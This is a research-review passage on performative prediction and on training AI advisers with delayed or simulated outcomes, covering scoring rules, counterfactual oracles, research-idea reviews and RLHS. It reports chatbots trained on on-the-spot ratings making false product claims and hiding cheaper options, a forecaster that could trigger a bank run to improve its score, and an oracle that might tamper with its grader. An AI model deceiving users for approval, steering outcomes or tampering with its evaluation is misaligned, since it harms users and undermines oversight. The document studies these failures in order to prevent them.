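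A calibration check can detect this lie, unlike the lies that decision markets reward. If the forecaster gave many such banks a 100% chance of a run, only 80% of them would suffer one.

The direction of the error depends on how people react to the forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies two patterns. In "drift", the event has some probability without the forecast, and the forecast moves that probability toward the announced number. In the bank example, the probability without the forecast is 60%, and the forecast moves it halfway to the announced number. Under drift, forecasters overstate the probability of the more likely outcome. In "reversion", an extreme forecast makes the outcome less certain, for instance because a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory seems assured. Forecasters then understate the probability of the more likely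 outcome.

### Why a different scoring rule doesn't help much

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every strictly proper rule has this problem. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is an influence function whose only fixed point is that probability, but under which some other report scores better. If a smooth influence function is drawn at random, then under mild conditions the probability that the best report is a fixed point between 0 and 1 is zero.

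The reason lies in the convex curve G behind every strictly proper rule. With higher scores better, a forecaster who announces p expects

G(p) + (f(p) − p)G′(p).

The slope of this expression is

f′(p)G′(p) + (f(p) − p)G″(p).

At a fixed point, the second part is zero, but the forecaster can still gain by moving away unless f′(p)G′(p) is also zero. This product is zero only if small changes in the forecast don't influence the outcome or the curve is flat at that point. For the Brier and logarithmic scores, the curve is flat only at 50%.

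Setting the slope to zero also shows how inaccurate the best report can be:

p − f(p) = f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p).

Suppose that changing the forecast by one percentage point changes the true probability by at most L percentage points. The forecast with the best expected score then differs from the resulting true probability by at most 50L percentage points under the Brier score and about 22L under the logarithmic score. If L is 0.1, these limits are 5 and 2.2 points. When L is less than 1, dividing either limit by 1 − L gives the greatest possible distance between that forecast and the fixed point, where the forecast equals the probability it produces. With L at 0.1, this distance is about 5.6 points under the Brier score.

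Oesterheld and colleagues checked the Brier limits with simulations. For yes/no events with linear influence functions, the worst errors reached the limit for slopes up to 0.5. The errors shrank at steeper slopes, because almost any forecast is then self-fulfilling. They also simulated 948 random influence functions for questions with five possible outcomes. The average inaccuracy was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7. The location of the fixed point affected the errors more than the strength of the influence did. These are toy models, and nobody knows how steep the influence function of a real published forecast would be.

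For yes/no events, an organizer can make the error as small as desired by using a rule whose curve G has slope G′(p) = e^(Kp). The ratio G′/G″ is then 1/K, so a large K keeps the best report close to f(p). But a large K also makes the penalties for misreporting very uneven. Keeping the error below one percentage point when L is 0.5 takes a K of 50. The same small misreport then lowers the expected score about 72 billion times as much at a 75% chance as at a 25% chance. Training on such scores would give a model almost no incentive to be accurate about the less likely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with a guarantee of this kind, the penalties for misreporting grow exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

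### Which future the forecaster selects

Even an honest forecaster may have a choice of futures. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a bank run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The newspaper's AI could announce any of the three and be accurate. Its expected Brier loss would be 0.09 at 10% and at 90%, and 0.24 at 60%. The expected score is therefore the same whether the forecast leaves the bank likely to survive or likely to fail.

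A forecaster that cared only about its score, and didn't have to be honest, would start a run on a bank that could have survived. Its best report is 100%, which makes the true probability 94.6% and the expected loss 0.054. Among low forecasts, the smallest expected loss is about 0.078, which it gets by announcing 3% when the true probability is 8%.

The organizer could deduct an extra 0.1 whenever a run happens, which is enough to make the safe end more attractive. This deduction wouldn't change the incentive for honesty if the forecaster had no influence over whether a run happens. When the forecaster does have influence, the deduction rewards them for preventing runs, and the organizer has to decide how bad a run is.

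A fixed point can also be accurate but unhelpful. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, imagine a patient whose risk of a blood clot is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat patients in proportion to a computer's risk score, the score might settle at 30%. The score is then accurate, because it leads the doctor to give a milder treatment that reduces the risk to 30%. But the untreated risk of 50% would justify more treatment than the patient gets.

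### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that only answers questions and can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It usually receives a reward of zero and is switched off before people read its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and applies a proper scoring rule. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the probability the event would have if nobody saw the forecast.

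Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that the random choice of which questions to score should come after the system has answered. As long as the system can't predict the choice, it can't tell the scored questions from the rest, so good behaviour on the scored questions should carry over to the others.

The drawback is that the answers people read can be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if the prediction stayed hidden. If investors and customers saw the prediction, the profit became 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 with the prediction hidden therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. A published prediction for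 this company would be correct only at the fixed point, 10.5, which training did not reward the network for reporting.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If AIRO's forecasts of catastrophe led governments to make AI safer, the useful number would be the risk without those forecasts. The paper also proposes a variant that hides answers only inside the AI's planning model, so nobody has to withhold the real ones. The forecasts then depend on how well the model represents a world where nobody sees them.

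Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate how often a model's predictions should be withheld. They considered a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Treatment lowers the risk of women with high scores, so a model retrained on their outcomes would underestimate the danger. To avoid this, doctors could treat some women without calculating a score, and developers could update the model using only those women's outcomes. Withholding more scores makes the next model more accurate, but more women receive less well-targeted treatment.

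For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best number of scores to hide was 10,271 (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438), or 2.6%, under one method. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of illnesses. The calculation used published figures and synthetic data. If the model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of cases, the best number grows with the square root of the population, so four times as many pregnancies would halve the share of scores to hide.

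Patients are a favourable case because hiding one woman's score barely affects the others. With public forecasts, an organizer who hid 2.6% of the answers would need to ask about 3,900 questions to collect 100 scores. The organizer would also have to keep each hidden answer secret until the event was over, even if the answer was a warning that could have saved lives.

A computer also has to be able to resolve the questions. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden. If the organizer responds to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first oracle's best answer has to allow for the second one's influence. In the discussion of Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), a reader pointed out that the same problem arises between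 competitors. If several firms run their own stock market oracles, hiding one firm's answer leaves the other firms' answers in circulation, unless all the firms hide their answers at the same time. Another reader objected that a capable oracle might tamper with the automatic grader, since it is a physical system.

### Training that ignores the influence

Developers can keep every forecast public and instead use training methods, described by Treutlein and Hudson, that treat the event's probability as fixed while they adjust the forecast. In the example with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, suppose the model first forecasts 20%. The true probability is then 40%, so training moves the forecast to 40%. That raises the true probability to 50%, and the forecast moves to 50%, then 55%, then 57.5%, approaching the fixed point of 60%. The training doesn't reward the model for shifting the event's probability to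 get a better score, so it gives the model no reason to exaggerate.

When there are several fixed points, the one a model reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank example with three fixed points, a model that starts just below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts just above 60% ends at 90%. The method favours neither the safe bank nor the run. Oesterheld and colleagues obtain a similar result for prediction markets, which settle close to a fixed point if no single trader has much influence.

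Some ordinary training already works this way. After each outcome, the algorithm calculates how the score would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different and the outcome had stayed the same. But Treutlein and Hudson warn that policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO, can bring back the incentive to influence outcomes, because they also reinforce forecasts that earned a good score by changing the event. This does no harm when developers train on past events or keep the forecasts private, since those forecasts influence nothing, but it matters if they train on forecasts that the public has read. The incentive can also return if developers try many training settings and keep those with the best total scores, because that favours models that influence outcomes.

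### Paying a fee instead of a score

Chan first adds an audit to a proper scoring rule. The forecaster receives a penalty if an auditor discovers a misreport, which is more likely the further the report is from the truth. In the example with one fixed point, if the expected penalty is (k/2)(p − 0.6)², the best report under the Brier score is 0.6 + 0.1/k, up to a maximum of 1. The best report is 70% for k = 1 and 61% for k = 10, so heavier penalties reduce the exaggeration but never remove it.

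Chan replaces the score with a constant fee and keeps the audit. The forecaster can't increase its fee by changing the event, so it does best by reporting 60% to avoid the penalty.

But the auditor needs a way to know what the honest report would have been, and a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. A court can order a bank to hand over documents that show what its analysts believed. Chan concedes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. Unlike a proper scoring rule, a flat fee also gives the forecaster no reason to gather information.

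### Forecasting each response separately

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. Suppose an outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and officials order distancing whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then makes the true probability 0%, and any other forecast makes it 100%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this example to argue for conditional forecasts. A forecast of "100% without distancing, 0% with it" is accurate whatever the officials do.

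Forecasting the outcome conditional on the action works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that when only the causal structure is known, an accurate forecast is guaranteed to exist only under these conditions. They fit a health ministry's response to a forecast better than a bank run, where thousands of depositors respond and a forecast conditional on how many withdraw their money leaves little to predict.

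Conditional forecasts alone don't ensure that the scoring rewards honesty, because a forecaster can still steer people towards the more predictable action, as in decision markets. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this for every way people might respond. They describe two solutions besides Hudson's competition between forecasters.

One applies when a decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. The forecaster receives

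value of the outcome + Δ × proper score,

with both the value and the proper score on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected values of any two actions must differ by more than Δ. A better action is then always worth more to the forecaster than a more predictable one, and the proper score rewards honesty about the action taken. Suppose option A has a 60% chance of success, option B has a 10% chance, and Δ is 0.4. With 1 minus the Brier loss as the proper score, the forecaster expects 0.904 from honest advice and only 0.464 from steering the decision maker to B. The organizer has to put a value on each outcome and know a minimum gap between the options in advance.

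The other solution removes the reward for predictability. The organizer needs several independent outcomes that follow the same forecast. If the event happens in a share m of n cases, a forecast of r receives the penalty

(m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

Subtracting the second term removes the effect of luck, so the expected penalty is (f(r) − r)², the loss from inaccuracy alone. In the example with one fixed point, the expected penalty is 0.04 for a forecast of 100% and zero for 60%. In principle, the method needs only two outcomes for each action, and it works even if the forecast also affects the outcome in ways other than through the action.

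In the example with three fixed points, however, the expected penalty is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the forecaster no longer has a reason to prefer a run but also has no reason to avoid one. The method also needs many similar cases. A hospital can apply one risk score to many similar patients, but a forecast about a run on a particular bank has only one outcome.

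## Research ideas reviewed before and after they were carried out

Plans are harder to score than forecasts of events such as bank runs, because no single event settles whether a plan was good. Research proposals are a useful test case because small projects take months rather than years, and researchers regularly judge both proposals and finished papers. In two linked studies at Stanford, experts reviewed research ideas before and after other researchers carried them out. Their scores allow a direct comparison of foresight and hindsight approval.

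### The ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 natural language processing researchers to each propose a project on prompting, which is changing a language model's instructions to get better results. An AI agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, discarded the 95% that were duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing where they came from.

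The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, significantly higher than the experts' average of 4.84. The overall scores were similar. The experts may not have offered their best work, since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot.

The reviewers often disagreed. When half of an idea's reviewers placed it in the top or bottom quarter, the other half agreed only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their overall scores barely correlated with their feasibility scores (0.10) but correlated strongly with their excitement scores (0.85).

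### The same ideas carried out

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the experts' ideas. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random, anonymous idea on one of them. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and submitted their code and a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews.

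| Average score | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on all four measures. The experts' ideas had higher final scores, but the difference was not significant when each idea counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but weak evidence that the experts' ideas were better.

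The scores fell partly because the first reviewers often assumed that an idea would work. One reviewer wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". A rating made on that assumption is little evidence of whether the idea will succeed. In the second round, almost all reviewers considered the actual results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. A developer who trained a model on the first scores would have rewarded it for ideas that sounded promising.

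Within each group, the first scores also poorly predicted which ideas were better. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the experts' ideas. But with so few ideas, only a correlation above about 0.4 could be distinguished from chance, and disagreement among reviewers would make any real relationship look weaker.

### Other explanations for the fall

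Some of the fall is probably due to chance in which ideas the researchers received. The AI ideas led on expected effectiveness by about 0.4 points among all the ideas in the first study, but by 1.17 among the 43 that researchers carried out. An unusually high average tends to fall when new reviewers score the same ideas. But the experts' ideas finished 0.66 points ahead, so even from a starting lead of 0.4, the AI ideas would have lost about 1.1 points relative to them.

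Researchers also spent longer on expert ideas, an average of 113 hours each compared with 94 for AI ideas. But reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and found them about equally faithful to the original proposals. Each idea was carried out only once, so a poor result could be due to the idea, the person who carried it out or chance.

The researchers made about three changes per project in both groups. In six AI projects, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. One of these ideas had received high excitement scores partly because it included ratings by native speakers, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Leaving out all six projects did not change the conclusions.

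The scores also depend on what academic reviewers value. Other researchers may learn from a careful experiment showing that a method fails, but it gets a low score for effectiveness on the review form.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models, and related studies differ on where AI research falls short. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers rated proposals from six models 11 points below human papers, with the weakness mainly in execution. They also flagged 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so their suspicions may have affected the ratings. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found the opposite pattern in economics, where AI research trailed human research by 2.23 standard deviations on idea quality and 0.90 on execution.

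### How hindsight misleads

The lower novelty scores suggest that hindsight can also mislead reviewers, since a disappointing experiment doesn't make an idea less original. The reviewers may have recognized familiar methods once they saw the details, but poor results may also have lowered their opinion of everything else.

Psychologists call this second possibility outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including everything relevant that the decision maker knew. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the patient died. Seven of the eight students who were asked said that outcomes should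 not affect their ratings, but those seven showed the bias too.

In another experiment, a fair roulette wheel decided the outcomes, so the decision maker could have no hidden information. On a scale from −30 to 30, choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 received an average rating of 7.5 if the gamble won and −6.5 if it lost.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Those who saw a success rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who saw a failure. The difference was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said that outcomes should not count. Experts show the bias too. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors scored the same diagnostic decisions 6.26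 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one.

Hindsight bias is a different error, in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it had seemed. Fischhoff (1975) had people read about an unfamiliar historical event, such as a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told each of four groups that a different outcome had occurred, and didn't tell a fifth group the outcome. People gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened.

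The evidence for this experiment is less secure. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of a related 1977 experiment. That replication had 608 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

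### Language models as judges

Hindsight bias may take a different form in language models than in people. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models short everyday situations and asked how likely an outcome was. In some trials, Jhang told the models what had happened but asked them to ignore it and predict from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the known outcome a slightly lower probability than when they had not been told, the reverse of the human error. Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher without the instruction to ignore the outcome, so a model judge's hindsight bias can depend on how the request is worded.

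These were probability estimates rather than ratings of plans. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues, in which models comparing clinical histories did show shifts consistent with hindsight bias. In catalogues of LLM judges' errors, the nearest equivalent to outcome bias is "fallacy oversight". *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes this as ignoring logical errors in the reasoning and checking only whether the final result is correct. A judge with this fault would approve of a bad plan that happened to work.

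### How much one outcome is worth

Outcomes do provide some evidence about decisions. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red draws and two blue ones, the chance of blue is 50%. A fifth draw of blue should raise it to about 57%, if every mix was equally likely at first. Similarly, a plan's success is a reason to think it was more likely to succeed than it seemed.

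It is usually a weak reason. Suppose a reviewer can't tell whether a plan had a 60% or a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the evidence favours 60% by

0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 to 1.

After one success, a reviewer who began undecided between a 50% and a 60% chance of success should be 55% confident that the chance was 60%. A failure would favour 50% by 1.25 to 1. If the true chance is 60%, it takes about 150 independent outcomes, on average, for the evidence to favour 60% by 20 to 1. One outcome is much stronger evidence when the chances being compared are far apart, since a success favours a 90% chance over a 10% chance by 9 to 1. But when the reviewer already knows the odds, as with the roulette wheel, the outcome provides no further evidence about them.

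Reviewers of a finished project often learn more than whether it succeeded. A paper can show that a method performed worse than a simple alternative on every dataset, and why. The 1.2 to 1 calculation doesn't include this advantage of hindsight.

### Reducing the errors

Judging many plans together averages out luck, and works best for comparing sources of plans, such as a model and a group of experts. If one source's plans succeed 60% of the time and the other's 50%, an organizer needs about 385 plans from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 103 hours per project, that is about 79,000 hours of work. Graded scores and automation can both reduce those hours. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes a follow-up in which Si and colleagues had computers carry out ideas for training language models. A search guided by the results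 beat the baselines, though reinforcement learning on the results could make the ideas less diverse. RLHS avoids real execution by simulating the outcome.

The sample must include successes as well as failures. Baron and Hershey note that people rarely set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making*, a 2026 review, recommends that surgeons also discuss good results and whether they achieved them for the right reasons.

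Another remedy is to record a plan's own predictions in advance and score those. A proposal might give a 70% chance that its method will beat the strongest existing one, and also forecast its cost and running time. One project can then resolve several forecasts, and nobody has to remember what the planner expected. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes Blank and colleagues' warning that researchers have taken for granted that recording predictions protects them from hindsight bias. Even if the record doesn't change how obvious a result feels, it still fixes the numbers to be scored.

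*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 28 attempts to repeat published studies. The forecast success rate was 70% in prediction markets and 65% in a survey, but only 57% of the attempts succeeded. With 28 outcomes, a gap this size could be due to chance.

Changing a plan can make its predictions impossible to score. In the execution study, researchers changed datasets 29 times across the 43 projects, and one AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. The scores would also favour projects that were certain to fail, as with the bakery plan.

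An organizer can prevent outcome bias by hiding the outcome while reviewers judge the reasoning. Relying on reviewers to ignore a known outcome is risky, because Aiyer and colleagues found the bias even among people who said that outcomes should not count. Hiding the outcome from a language model means leaving it out of the prompt and using a case that the model did not see in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a headline about Kodak's share price tripling in July 2020, for which a model's prediction probably came from memory.

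Hiding the outcome also removes the information that made the second round of reviews useful. An organizer could keep some of it by showing reviewers the experiment as it was run, without the results. Reviewers could then spot a missing comparison or an unworkable method and record their scores for novelty and soundness before seeing the results and scoring effectiveness. Recording a score first may itself help, because many of Baron and Hershey's students remembered how they had rated a decision and repeated that rating when they saw the decision again with a different outcome.

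## RLHS: approval given after a simulated outcome

The reviewers at Stanford could judge research ideas in hindsight only after other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours on each one. Liang and colleagues replace this wait with a simulation. In their training method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a language model generates what happens after a user acts on a chatbot's advice, and the evaluator sees that outcome before rating the advice.

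RLHS modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method in which people compare a model's responses and developers train the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. People usually compare responses as soon as they see them, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that most of the resulting datasets capture short-term preferences. Someone who has just received advice about a purchase can judge the advice only by how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the advice has shaped that expectation. A chatbot can therefore get better ratings by inventing good features for a product and playing down its bad ones.

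### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues start from U, the benefit that the user eventually gets. It adds up the value r of each step after the advice, with later steps counting for less:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N.

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and N is the number of steps. EU(s, z) is the average of U when the world is in state s and the user acts in state of mind z. The foresight value averages EU(s, z) over the user's own belief after the conversation, b(s | z), and the hindsight value averages it over a world model's belief, P(s | w).

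Suppose a customer needs a TV with 8K resolution, and the listing for one set doesn't give its resolution. The true chance that it has 8K is 30%. Buying a TV with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| Chatbot's answer | Customer's belief in 8K | Customer's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listing doesn't give the resolution | 30% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
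| The TV has 8K | 95% | Buys it | +0.90 | −0.40 |

On-the-spot ratings favour the false answer by 0.90, while ratings that follow the hindsight value penalize it by 0.40.

Users might learn to discount such claims. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) mathematically models sycophantic advice, which is biased towards what the user already thinks. In the model, rational users who know an AI's average bias correct for it, so it doesn't distort their choices in expectation, while naive users underestimate it. But even rational users treat an unusually strong bias as real evidence, so on-the-spot ratings would still reward a chatbot for exaggerating a little more than its users expect.

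Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally explains how flaws in human feedback can lead models to put agreement above accuracy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three open models at every major stage of training and found that sycophancy was typically well established before preference training began. If so, better-timed ratings would remove one cause of sycophancy, but developers would still have to train out the sycophancy a model had already learned.

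### From advice to rating

RLHS works as follows:

1. The chatbot answers the user's questions.
2. The user, usually a language model playing the part, decides what to do.
3. A world model generates what happens next.
4. The evaluator rates the advice, knowing both the conversation and the outcome.
5. The training algorithm makes highly rated advice more likely.

An evaluator with partial hindsight learns only how the user's choice turned out. With full hindsight, which Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight, the evaluator also learns about the options the user rejected. Seeing an outcome may lead to outcome bias, but developers can reduce the effect of luck by averaging over many runs of the simulation.

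Liang and colleagues argue that the outcomes can even come from the world model of the AI under training. This follows from the definition of the hindsight value, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. Developers can meet this condition by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Otherwise the claim that the TV has 8K might carry over into the simulation and produce a satisfied customer, which would turn the hindsight value back into a foresight value.

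The paper's theorem concerns how far ahead the evaluator has to see. If each step is worth between −1 and 1, stopping after N steps can change the comparison between two pieces of advice by at most

2γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9, this limit falls to 0.09 after 50 steps. With γ at 0.99, it takes about 760 steps to get that low. At one step a day, that is roughly the two years the bakery's owner would have to wait anyway. The theorem also assumes that the outcomes are correct, so it gives no protection against a simulator's mistakes.

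If those mistakes don't depend on the conversation, the chatbot can't gain by influencing them, but it can still gain by steering the user towards whatever the simulator overrates. Suppose the simulator gives the TV a 70% chance of having 8K. The false answer then has a simulated hindsight value of +0.40, compared with 0 for the honest one, so training would reward the lie. The simulator only has to put the chance below 50% for training to favour the honest answer in this example.

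### Shops, restaurants and courses

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers on ten kinds of product, such as TVs and refrigerators. Each customer chose between three options and needed a feature that only the chatbot could check for, though its information was sometimes incomplete. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customer. It questioned the chatbots of two stores, bought a product or nothing at each, and picked the store with the better service.

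Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each of two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 other cases. They tried several training algorithms, including PPO and DPO. PPO trains a separate model to predict the preferences, then trains the chatbot to score well with it. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings and true utility both on a scale from −1 to 1.

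| Algorithm | Evaluator's information | World model | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Conversation only | – | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | The chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Conversation only | – | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers loved the chatbots trained on on-the-spot ratings, although these customers would have done better by buying nothing. One of these chatbots told a customer who needed an 8K TV that two of the three sets were 8K, when none were. The version trained with hindsight gave the correct answer, and the customer left without a TV. Still, the hindsight version's average utility for customers was a modest 0.18, compared with 0 for buying nothing.

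The choice of world model made little difference. Using the chatbot's own model lowered utility from 0.18 to 0.12, with published margins of about 0.03 and 0.04. But the simulator only had to determine correctly whether a product met the customer's requirements, which is easy for a weak model.

Liang and colleagues added two settings in the version published in July 2026. One chatbot recommended restaurants in ten cuisines and another advised on online courses in ten subjects. A diner might insist on fresh fish, or a student on a certificate. RLHS did substantially better than RLHF in all three settings.

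The effects also carried over to tests unrelated to shopping. On HaluEval, which measures whether models can spot invented content, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question-answering items was 57% before the extra training, 50% after RLHF and 58% after RLHS. On summaries, it was 58%, 51% and 60%. Most of the gap between RLHF and RLHS on these two tasks therefore came from RLHF lowering accuracy.

Simulated people don't solve the problem if their approval comes too early. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3%, but deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%.

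### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other with partial hindsight. Ten people used each chatbot in each of ten scenarios. Participants picked questions from a menu, read answers the chatbot had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

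| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The 0.05 difference between the on-the-spot ratings has a standard error of about 0.14, so it could easily be chance. A company that collected only these ratings would have no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. Across the ten scenarios, the rate of false claims was 80% for RLHF and 0% for RLHS.

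The ratings after the outcome differed by 1.06 points (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), but this p-value is calculated as if all 200 people's ratings were independent. People in the same scenario with the same chatbot read answers from the same small set, so their ratings may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would rise from 0.19 to about 0.45. The difference would still be more than twice its standard error, so the result probably holds, but it would be much less certain.

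A separate study checked the simulated customer against 30 people in each of ten scenarios. Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, since a simulator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 20 attempts.

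### What the customer never finds out

Partial hindsight still allows another kind of deception. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain.

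Liang and colleagues measure utility in such cases by dividing the lowest suitable price by the price paid. Here that gives 770/950, or 0.81, whereas buying the cheaper dishwasher would have given 1. With full hindsight, the customer would learn about the cheaper dishwasher. Real customers seldom learn how the options they rejected would have turned out, so in this respect a simulation can give better feedback than waiting for the real outcome.

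### Harder cases than a missing feature

The experiments tested RLHS where hindsight is easiest to simulate. Product data show whether a TV has 8K, so the developers could have checked the chatbot's claims directly. Nobody can look up whether the bakery will succeed, so a simulator would have to predict its rent, competitors and customers. If the adviser and the simulator both overestimate how many people will walk past the shop, RLHS will reward a bad plan. The experiments also used only small models from 2023 and 2024.

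Long delays make this more likely. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains that estimating long-term effects with language models requires simulated short-term responses to match those of real people, and real short-term responses to predict the long-term result. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives an example where the second condition fails. AI that sought a relationship with its users made them feel 2.5 percentage points better in the moment than AI that avoided one, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions and brought no improvement in long-term wellbeing.

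Liang and colleagues expect RLHS to improve as world models become more capable, but research on simulated users suggests that capability alone may not be enough. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an assistant, changing only the simulated user, and then tested them with 283 people. The copy trained with a role-playing language model beat the original assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages beat it 58% of the time. In automated tests, a larger simulator helped only if it was fine-tuned in this way. The customer in RLHS is also a role-playing model, but Suh and colleagues rewarded the quality of conversations, not their consequences.

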